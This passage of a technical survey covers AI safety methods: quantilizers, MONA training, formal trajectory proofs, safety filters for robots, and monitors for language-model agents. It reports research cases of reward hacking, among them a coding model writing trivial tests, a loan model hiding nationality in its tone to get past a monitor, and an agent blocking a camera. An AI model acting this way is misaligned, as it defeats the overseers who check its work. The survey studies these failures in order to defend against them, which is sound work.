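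Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so the results don't match the guarantee well. One reason may be that the quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best recorded runs, while the theorem applies to an exact draw from the trusted distribution.

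In practice, designers usually have to learn the trusted distribution as well. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine a common method of training language models, which rewards good answers but penalises departures from a base model that only predicts text. They argue that this penalty may not keep an agent safe, because a predictor that is uncertain what a trusted person would do in an unfamiliar situation may give some probability to harmful actions that the person would never take. The quantilizer's bound has the same weakness, because it is a multiple of the learned distribution's expected harm, which may be much higher than the person's. A comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought also describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

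### Training without later outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) change how an agent learns instead of how it chooses among finished plans. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They call it multi-step when it needs at least two steps together and no single step is enough. The steps in the payment-order example combine in a similar way, but here training favours the combination.

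In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the action at step t to increase the expected total

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

An early action that earns nothing by itself can therefore become more likely because it makes a later reward possible. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, uses only

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, and may take as long as necessary to think ahead, but mustn't base the judgement on what actually happened. The agent can still learn long plans, provided the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

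Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 for the share of tests its program passed, but nothing for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern appeared across ten training runs of each kind. (The model was already good at programming, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.)

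In the second, the same model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. The summary was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time, and whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. When a teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary praised the low ratio of debt to income if the teacher was Welsh, but warned of very little disposable income if the teacher was English.

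They confirmed this by changing only the nationality in the applications. The ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same, close to the best possible without using nationality. The monitor may have mattered little, although the result is sometimes taken as a model learning to evade it. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still avoided mentioning it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

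The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The run is supposed to end when the camera sees the first box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both into the hole and earn nearly twice as much. The agent learned to do this when its planning horizon was long enough. With MONA's horizon of one step and a perfect overseer, it pushed in one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they found a horizon at which it did so without learning the hack.

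### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its steps as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move baffled leading players at first but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had trouble finding it because the players wouldn't have approved it in advance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They saw MONA as a method for more capable systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

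Giving the overseer more information can make things worse. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the decision-making model completed each task, and its result served as the approval for the summary. The agent was still rewarded for each summary as a single step, but it again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to it. A prediction market could cause the same problem if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly predicted a high reward without saying why.

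MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be hard if a very capable system can do serious damage in a single step. Although MONA removes the training pressure towards multi-step hacks, an agent may still carry one out because of something it learned elsewhere, such as in earlier training.

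MONA's step-by-step approach is consistent with the quantilizer result, where choosing step by step was far more dangerous than choosing once, because the danger depends on where the scores come from. The harmful sequence in the €1 million example is selected only if every one of its steps scores well. Ordinary training can produce such scores because it passes the reward for the completed sequence back to the earlier steps. Under MONA, the overseer would have to favour each of those steps without seeing what it led to. If the overseer's preferences are unrelated to the harm, the sequence is, on average, no more likely than before. The overseer could still favour those steps by coincidence or because of a shared misconception, so MONA gives a reason to expect fewer harmful combinations but doesn't replace the bound.

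### Do whole plans still need checking?

They do, because plans can fail even when nothing has selected them for failing. The office agent that emails the payroll, the three payments of €350 and the robot in the closed passage all went wrong without any multi-step optimisation. An overseer with foresight might stop some of these failures. For example, someone who knows the hospital would refuse to let the robot through the self-closing door. But the overseer still approves one step at a time, and this check is only as good as the overseer's memory of earlier steps and predictions about later ones.

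MONA applies to training, so it doesn't restrain a planner that compares 25-step plans at run time. A designer could limit that planner to one step and have it rank its options by an overseer's approval, but the planner would then depend on the overseer for all its foresight.

Removing the search does make tests more informative. If dangerous combinations arise only by accident, they should occur about as often in operation as in tests under the same conditions, so a few thousand runs without a failure are good evidence that they are rare. If a search favours them, it may select them even though they are rare among ordinary plans, and a test with a weaker search can be badly misleading, as in the calculation with ten and 9,000 candidates. Ruling out such plans altogether requires a written rule for which trajectories are safe and a proof that the plan follows it. For the SmartVault, that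 rule would have to refer to the diamond itself, since a plan with the photograph would satisfy any rule about the video.

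## How can a whole trajectory be proved safe?

Proving that a plan is safe requires a written rule that separates allowed trajectories from forbidden ones, a model with a known limit on its error, and an argument that the plan follows the rule in every future the model allows. The plan must also end in a safe state, such as a standstill, because danger can continue after the plan ends. Engineers can meet these requirements for a robot with simple, well-measured physics. For a planner with a learned world model, the error limit is usually unknown, and recent research has tried several ways to compensate.

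### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators about time to the ordinary logic of "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). G p means that p holds now and at every later step, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. Schneider's version of the payroll rule becomes

G(read → G ¬send).

The formula means that whenever the agent reads the payroll file, it sends no email from that step on. The inner G serves the same purpose as the two-state automaton that recorded whether the agent had read the file, and standard software can translate the formula into that automaton.

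The rule for the hospital robot is longer:

G(d > 0) ∧ G ¬theatre ∧ G(exit → F≤60 ¬exit) ∧ F delivered.

The robot's distance d to the nearest obstacle is always above zero. The robot is never in the operating theatre, and whenever it is in front of the fire exit, it moves away within 60 seconds. At some point it delivers the parcel.

In a plan of finite length, "always" only means until the last step. A plan that ends 10 centimetres from the wall, still moving towards it at 2 metres per second, satisfies G(d > 0), so the proof must also show that the system can stay safe after the plan ends.

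Some temporal logics also give each trajectory a margin. For G(d > 0), the margin is the smallest value of d along the trajectory. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will never come within 40 centimetres of anything, and its prediction of d is never off by more than 30 centimetres. Then the real robot stays at least 10 centimetres clear, which proves that it satisfies the rule. Justifying the 30-centimetre error bound is usually the hard part.

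### Covering every future

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system could be in after each step. In the delivery robot's four-brake plan, the robot starts 3 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, and its braking can be anywhere between the wet and dry figures. Its distance from the wall is between 2.06 and 2.13 metres after half a second, 1.25 and 1.50 metres after one second, 0.56 and 1.13 metres after one and a half seconds, and 0 and 1 metre after two seconds. The last range includes the wall, so the plan isn't safe.

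In general, let f give the next state, and let W be the set of possible disturbances. If the system could be in any state in Rₜ, then one step later it could be in any state in

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, aₜ, w) : s ∈ Rₜ, w ∈ W }.

The plan is safe if none of these sets contains a forbidden state. For a moving machine, the proof also has to cover the moments between steps. Software can rarely compute the sets exactly, so it computes somewhat larger ones with simple shapes, such as boxes. If the larger sets avoid the wall, the robot does too, but a box that touches the wall may be a false alarm.

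A robot that replans doesn't follow one fixed plan, so the analysis would have to include the planner, with its thousands of random candidates. It is easier to work backwards from the failures, because the result then holds whatever the planner proposes. The usual method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Let ℓ(s) be the margin in state s, negative if s breaks the rule. The method looks for a function V that satisfies

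V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

V(s) is the smallest margin along the best trajectory that starts in s. If V(s) is zero or more, s is viable. If it is negative, the robot will break the rule whatever it does, even if it has not done so yet. When the surroundings can interfere, the formula also takes the worst case over disturbances after each action.

The computation starts with V = ℓ and applies the formula repeatedly. In the closed passage, the failures are entering the theatre and blocking the exit for more than a minute. If each step is one second, the first round makes V negative for a robot that has stood in the passage for 60 seconds, because it will fail whatever it does next. The second round does the same for 59 seconds, and after about sixty rounds V is negative at the moment the door closes. A filter that uses V would therefore keep the robot from going through the door.

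An exact computation needs a table of states. With 100 values for each variable, three variables take a million entries and six take a trillion.

### How errors grow over a plan

Suppose a model's prediction of a robot's position is off by at most 1 centimetre after one step. Later steps add new errors and may also enlarge old ones, for example when a robot pushes a box slightly off-centre and each push turns the box further. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds at most ε, the error after n steps is at most

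ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

With L at 1.1 and ε at 1 centimetre, the bound is 6 centimetres after 5 steps and 11.6 metres after 50. If L is 1, the errors only add up, and the bound is 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If L is 0.9, as it might be for a controller that steers back towards the planned path, the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres.

A bound of 11.6 metres is too loose to prove the robot safe in a corridor 2 metres wide, although the robot may stay much closer to its predicted path. Training a more accurate model gives limited help, because halving ε halves the bound but a little over seven more steps double it again.

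An exact measurement resets the error bound to zero. Measuring every 5 steps therefore keeps the bound from exceeding 6 centimetres over the 50 steps. If the measurements are accurate only to within 2 centimetres, the bound peaks at 9.3 centimetres.

But a measurement corrects the robot's estimate of its position, not the position itself. If the robot keeps following a fixed plan, the proof still has to allow for it ending up 11.6 metres off course. To benefit from the measurement, the robot has to steer back or make a new plan. A proof made before departure must then cover every new plan the robot might choose, and it still has to rule out a collision within the five steps before the next measurement.

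### A backup plan at every step

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, handle replanning by ensuring that a safe plan is always left over from the previous step. Their predictive safety filter sits between the machine and its controller, which may be a planner, a person or a program still learning by trial and error. When the controller proposes an action, the filter searches for a backup plan of N steps that keeps every predicted state and action within the limits. The plan must end in a terminal set, a known set of states in which a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The filter chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the proposal, and the machine carries out that action, which is the proposal itself whenever a valid backup plan can start with it.

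For the fast robot in the braking example, the terminal set could be standing still. The robot is 10 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second, and the controller proposes another second at full speed. No backup plan starts that way, so the filter makes the robot spend that second braking at about 1.6 metres per second squared, the gentlest braking that still lets it stop before the wall. The filter has to look far enough ahead to find such a plan. Stopping takes at least three seconds, so a filter that looked only two seconds ahead would find no plan, even though the robot could still stop safely.

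The filter must still have a backup plan after each action it approves, and with an exact model it always does. Suppose the filter has found the plan u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ and the machine has carried out u₀. The remaining actions still lead to the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. The filter can therefore follow them whenever it fails to find a new plan of full length, and it uses the new plan when it finds one. The existence of a backup plan is thus an invariant, however often the planner revises its own plan.

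The terminal set can be small because, as *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) explains, the states from which a backup controller safely reaches an invariant set form a larger invariant set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that reachability analysis computes the safe set explicitly and a barrier function describes it by a formula, whereas a predictive filter only searches for one plan from the current state. With linear dynamics and flat-sided limits, that search is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. With nonlinear dynamics, it is a nonconvex problem, and the software may miss a plan that exists. This makes the machine slower or more hesitant but not unsafe, because it can still follow the rest of the old plan.

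A cheaper variant, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for the best one.

These filters certify the backup plan, not the plan the controller intends to follow. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) calls this a structural limitation of all such filters. Suppose a robot's backup is always to stop, and its route crosses a strip of floor where it must not stop. Driving straight across would be safe, but the filter rejects it if braking at some point along the way would leave the robot on the strip.

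### Allowing for an inexact model

When the model is inexact, the leftover plan may no longer work, because the machine isn't quite where the model predicted. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the limits stricter for later steps of the backup plan. At step i they shrink every limit by the fraction

ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ).

This is the same sum as before, with √ρ in place of L. They assume that some controller can shrink small deviations from the plan, so ρ is below 1. That controller must exist, but the filter doesn't need to have it. The filter also keeps its backup plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain.

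They prove that for any such tightening, the filter works if the model's error stays within a small enough limit. If a backup plan exists at the start, and the probability that the error stays within that limit at every future step is p, then the machine obeys all its constraints forever with probability at least p. Staying within the error limit on most steps, or on average, isn't enough.

In Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulated test, a program learned to swing a pendulum upright without letting it go past 185 degrees (upright is 180). With ρ at 0.99 and ε at 0.02, the limit shrinks to 181 degrees one step ahead and to 118 degrees nineteen steps ahead. A backup plan of about 60 steps would have no permitted states left at its end, so the filter plans only 20. With the filter, the program succeeded after eight attempts without breaking a limit, whereas the same program without it broke limits.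 The filter intervened less as the model improved. But even in this small example, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening by simulating many cases rather than deriving it from a proved error limit.

A backup plan can also include corrections for disturbances. In *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), each backup action depends on the disturbances so far, and the proof covers every sequence of disturbances within the bound, but none that exceed it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second search that always has a solution and steers the machine back towards states with a proper backup plan.

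### Filters inside a learned world model

A world model can learn from videos what happens when a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, even though nobody can write equations of motion for the sweets sliding out. SafeDreamer (2023) was an early system of this kind, and Wang and colleagues list it as a representative defence at the planning stage. It extended Dreamer with a predicted safety cost and kept the expected total low, which still allows occasional violations. The latent safety filters of 2025 and 2026 instead estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure.

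*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents the first filter described here. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier that learns to recognise failures from the latent state supplies ℓ. Reinforcement learning then approximates V and learns a fallback policy from futures generated by the world model. At run time, the filter predicts the state after the proposed action and switches to the fallback if V falls below a threshold.

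They first tested it on a simulated car, for which they could compute the true V. With only camera images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 states in which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, the learned fallback avoided it 240 times. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the fallen blocks at step 28, but V had turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20%.

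A deliberately bad policy for lifting an open bag of Skittles with a real robot arm spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose stiffer bags move differently. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the model's predictions of motion didn't generalise to them.

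The training formula introduces an error of its own. To make learning stable, it replaces the equation for V with

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z is the latent state, z′ is the predicted next state and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose ℓ is 1 in every state before an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. The value n steps before the failure is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, it is negative six steps ahead but positive seven steps ahead, so a perfectly trained filter would still rate a doomed state as safe. Values of γ closer to 1 push this horizon further out, and a threshold above zero helps too.

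### When the model is confidently wrong

A latent filter can only protect against outcomes that its world model predicts. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the car's planned path led into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump back out to a safe place. V learns from these predictions, so it rates driving toward the region as safe.

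They train several extra predictors, and their filter treats strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. They tested it from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The last row uses a cruder measure of disagreement, which is also affected by ordinary randomness.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
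| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter with disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction on recorded trajectories. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by treating a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. In a test with the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

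Predictors trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) let a simulated car enter a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors kept agreeing, and the car crashed. Their method instead measures the error directly, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image. It draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest V in the ball. With this method, the error jumped in the slippery zone, the ball grew, and the filter turned the car away in time.

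They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In the trials where the filter received camera images that were ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the others. Their method takes about 40 milliseconds per step instead of about 18, which is still fast enough for 15 steps per second.

Their theorem bounds only the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball, not the number of dropped tomatoes. With the settings from the tomato trials and a run of 150 steps, or ten seconds, that share is at most 56%, with a probability of at least 75%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal call the method reactive and say that it offers no formal safety guarantee. If the slippery zone began right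 in front of the obstacle, the error would show up too late.

### Changing the rule at run time

A latent filter normally enforces only the rule it learned. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user set the forbidden outcome with an image. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter that accepts rules in ordinary language, such as an instruction not to disturb a certain object. In simulated tasks, the filter reduced violations and partly generalized to rules it hadn't seen in training. This is convenient, but a proof needs an explicit rule, and the filter relies on a network's interpretation of a sentence. Tabbara and colleagues also point to a more formal approach by So and colleagues (2026), whose filters for temporal-logic rules break a rule into simpler parts, each with its own V, and switch between them as the task progresses.

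### What is still proved

Most of what is still proved for the latent filters is conditional. If the world model, the failure classifier and V were all exact, the filter would keep the robot out of every avoidable failure. Nakamura and colleagues make the weaker claim that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure in its own representation of the world. The statistical guarantees cover single components, and nobody has yet shown how to combine them into a bound on the probability that the robot spills, collides or drops something. Treating V as a certificate anyway would produce what Liu and colleagues call a predictive safety illusion.

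A proof that doesn't rely on the learned part, such as the one for the braking rule, holds however inaccurate the world model is. The braking proof covers collisions with the wall but not spilled sweets.

### What the computation costs

Checking one plan in a known deterministic model takes little computation. The computer runs the model once per step and updates the automaton for the rule, so a plan of 50 steps takes twice as long as one of 25. This is the easiest case, and the only one in which examining a single predicted trajectory is enough to determine whether the plan is safe.

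If each step can turn out in three ways, a 25-step plan has about 850 billion possible futures. Many of them pass through the same states, so software tracks sets of states instead of separate futures. The work then depends on the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact that matters, as it did with every two-state rule.

Finding a safe plan is harder than checking one. For problems described by yes-or-no facts, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete when each action has only one possible outcome, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. When an action can have several outcomes, any method provably needs exponential time in the worst case.

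Neural networks are also hard to verify. For the common type whose units are either on or off, proving that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifying a 1,000-unit model's predictions over 25 steps is like verifying a single network with 25,000 units. Solvers can rule out most on-off patterns without trying them, but the boxes they use in place of exact sets also grow from step to step, as the error did when L was 1.1. Latent states make the table method impractical. The simulated car's world model used 544 numbers to describe a scene with three true variables, and a table with only two possible values for each number would need more than 10¹⁶³ entries.

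Partial observation is the hardest case. A robot that can't see round a corner has to plan for every situation consistent with what it has seen. If a hidden trolley has 100 possible positions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of positions that the robot hasn't ruled out. Deciding whether a plan is sure to reach its goal can then take doubly exponential time. If outcomes have probabilities and the plan has no time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether there is a policy that reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

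These are worst cases, and real corridors have structure that software can exploit. Checking a certificate is also often far easier than finding one, because a verifier given a candidate for V only has to confirm that it has the right properties.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof from robots to AI systems in general. Their 2024 proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. If the verifier can't produce a proof or a sound bound on the probability of a violation, the certificate may be an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable as the computation continues. Ideally, society would decide the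 acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, and developers would have to show that their systems meet it once those systems pass some threshold of capability or risk.

They argue that testing can't provide this assurance for powerful systems. Testers spent months examining ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a planner, unlike a bridge, can search for conditions that its engineers overlooked.

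Critics mostly accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply the model and the specification. A chatbot affects the world through the people who read its messages, and no one has a bound on the error in predicting what people will do. If the model includes the possibility that some reader might do something terrible after any message, the verifier would approve no messages. If the model leaves that possibility out, the certificate wouldn't cover the harm. Attackers also look for whatever the model omits. For example, they can work out a secret key from a computer's power consumption when the proof covers only its software.

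Writing the specification is just as difficult. A rule against causing harm requires formal definitions of "harm" and "cause", and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of them. But a specification learned from human judgements could have the same blind spots as the SmartVault's evaluator.

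Supporters can reply that tests rest on assumptions too, and that others can at least examine the assumptions in a world model. This is a good argument for a power grid or a medical pump, where engineers already have usable models. It is weaker for a general assistant, because the list of assumptions might be too long for anyone to examine, or wrong.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work in critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that such systems should be deployed only in this way. It has since changed course and cancelled a planned machine-learning phase. ARIA (2025) explained in a November interview that the programme's leaders expected ordinary AI progress to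 deliver many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and thought they would more likely than not fund none of the applicants.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that phase to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, for example through verified software.

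Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also mentions microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because people designed the systems and can describe them far more exactly than a hospital. Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The obstacle to this kind of verification has been the labour of writing proofs, but AI agents can now do much of that work. A small, trusted program checks each finished proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it.

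People still have to check the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker can't. If an agent drafts a payroll rule that covers email but forgets shared calendars, the proof will pass the checker, and a person has to notice the gap. Ammann wants tools that reveal hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and says it is still an open question how much the programme depends on the AI agents being reliable.

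## How well do checks of whole trajectories work on language-model agents?

Checks of the whole run catch some dangerous sequences that per-step checks approve. It is still unclear how much they add, because the studies that compare the two use small sets of simulated runs, and the checks differ in other ways besides how much of the run they receive.

Unlike a robot in a corridor, an office agent has no equations of motion that a check could use. Its actions are tool calls, each with a function name and arguments, such as the address and text of an email. The effect of a call depends on that text, on who reads it and on software that other people maintain. The rules are usually written in ordinary language. An instruction not to share confidential information with outsiders does not specify which information is confidential or who counts as an outsider.

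Even a complete record of the run may not be enough. *TRACE* (2026) presents a model for judging whole runs and describes a case that the model got wrong. A user asks an agent to speed up an assembly line. The agent reads the settings, raises the speed from 5 to 8, leaves the temperature at 180 and confirms the change. Every call in this short run is legitimate, but raising the speed without any safeguards can be dangerous, which the model missed because it lacked knowledge of the machine.

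Language-model agents seldom have a finished plan to check in advance, so a live check examines the run so far together with the next proposed call. Unlike a simpler check, it carries a record from step to step. That record can be a few facts that a written rule mentions, an overall level of risk, or the full text of the run.

### Checking the run against a written rule

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write safety rules in temporal logic and check them on language models that control simulated household robots. One of their rules is

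G(oven on → ¬ paper near oven),

which means that there is never kitchen paper near the oven while the oven is on. To check it, software needs to keep track of only two facts.

Someone first has to translate the rule from English into a formula, and Zhan and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They counted a translation as correct only if exactly the same runs satisfied the model's formula and the intended one. DeepSeek V3.1 translated 84.5% of the rules correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 82.1% and GPT-5 51.4%. GPT-5 got 99.3% of the rules about order right (such as "if the agent turns the oven on, it must later turn it off"), but only 36.7% of the rules that forbid a state. A formula stricter than the intended one also counts as wrong, so some of these errors would cause false alarms rather than missed dangers.

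They then checked plans against the correct formulas. The four strongest models followed the rules in 74% to 97% of their plans when the prompt included the formulas, and in 68% to 83% when it didn't mention safety. But a plan to heat the oven may not say where the paper is, so software can check the oven rule only on the run itself. In a second simulator with more physical detail, only 6% to 15% of these models' runs followed every rule. In some runs, the robot put a phone in a wet sink or placed a lit candle next to toilet paper.

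The drop doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison, because the second simulator has different tasks and more physical rules. Zhan and colleagues trace many of the violations to the coordinates the models supplied and to low-level controllers with no safety checks. A check on the plan can't detect either fault.

In one study, researchers ran each task five times and merged the runs into a tree so that software could check every branch. The tree contains only what happened in those five runs. If a robot breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, there is a 59% chance that it won't break the rule in any of the five.

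A formal check applies the rule as written without error, provided that facts such as "near" are labelled correctly. Zhan and colleagues use it to grade finished plans and runs, not to stop a live agent. They therefore don't report its detection rate, false alarms or warning time, and they don't compare it with a per-step check.

### Forecasting a violation

A forecast can provide a warning before the agent breaks a rule. Dhodapkar and Pishori summarize a run in three entries: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules map these entries to one of five risk levels. The researchers counted how often agents in recorded runs moved from one level to another in a single step.

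| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

An agent in the "mild" state has a 23.5% chance of reaching "violated" within two steps. It can get there directly (13%), after one more step at "mild" (0.74 × 13%), or through "elevated" (0.13 × 7%). Over five steps, the same calculation gives about 46%.

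Suppose the office agent has to summarise the payroll and email the summary to the team.

1. The agent looks up the team's addresses in an internal directory. It has read internal data and changed nothing, so the level is "safe". The table gives a 27% chance of a violation within five steps.
2. It opens the payroll file, which counts as sensitive. The level rises to "mild" and the forecast to 46%.
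3. It saves a summary. The level stays at "mild".
4. It sends the email. Sensitive data, a network tool and an action that nobody can undo together make "violated".

Agents behave differently in different kinds of work, so the monitor has a separate table for each kind. In communication tasks, the forecast at "mild" is 85%. In system administration and debugging, it stays below 5% at every level. The monitor usually raises the alarm at "mild", so here it would step in when the agent proposes to open the payroll file, two steps before the email.

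The levels are crude. The monitor tracks whether the agent sent an email but not what the email said, so it counts even a summary with every salary removed as a violation. The entry about undoing can also mislead, because it covers only the latest action. For example, if an agent emails the team about lunch, reads the payroll file and then permanently deletes a temporary file, it ends at "violated" under these rules, although it has sent no salary data.

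Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of 40 tasks in a simulated office, with Claude Sonnet as the agent. They used 285 runs to fit the tables and 72 to compare the forecast with three other checks.

| Check | Violating runs caught, of 38 | Safe runs flagged, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 17 (45%) | 19 (56%) |
| Language model, one step at a time | 20 (53%) | 13 (38%) |
| Same model, with the last three actions | 22 (58%) | 16 (47%) |
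| Forecast | 36 (95%) | 4 (12%) |

The forecast's alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, about 1.8 times as early as the better language-model judge's.

The comparison is biased towards the forecast, so the result is weaker evidence for following the whole run than it appears. The rules that track the agent's level also supplied the labels for 85% of the steps, and a second language model, Claude Haiku, supplied the rest. The judges had to identify violations without knowing those rules, so a judge that approved a properly censored email would count as having missed a violation.

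The type of task also predicts the outcome almost by itself. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical ones did. Flagging every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about the same as the forecast's performance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that tracking the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the type of task.

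### When a forecast stops too much

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) forecasts violations from yes-or-no facts that an expert chooses. For a household agent that must not leave a lit stove alone for long, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. When the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt so that it can reconsider.

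They tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The table allows an estimate of this agent's detection and false-alarm rates, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues don't report. Without a monitor, the two percentages add up to 100, so each run apparently counted as either unsafe or completed. If so, stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes and 82% of completions. At a threshold of 0.5, it prevented 47% of unsafe outcomes and 31% of completions.

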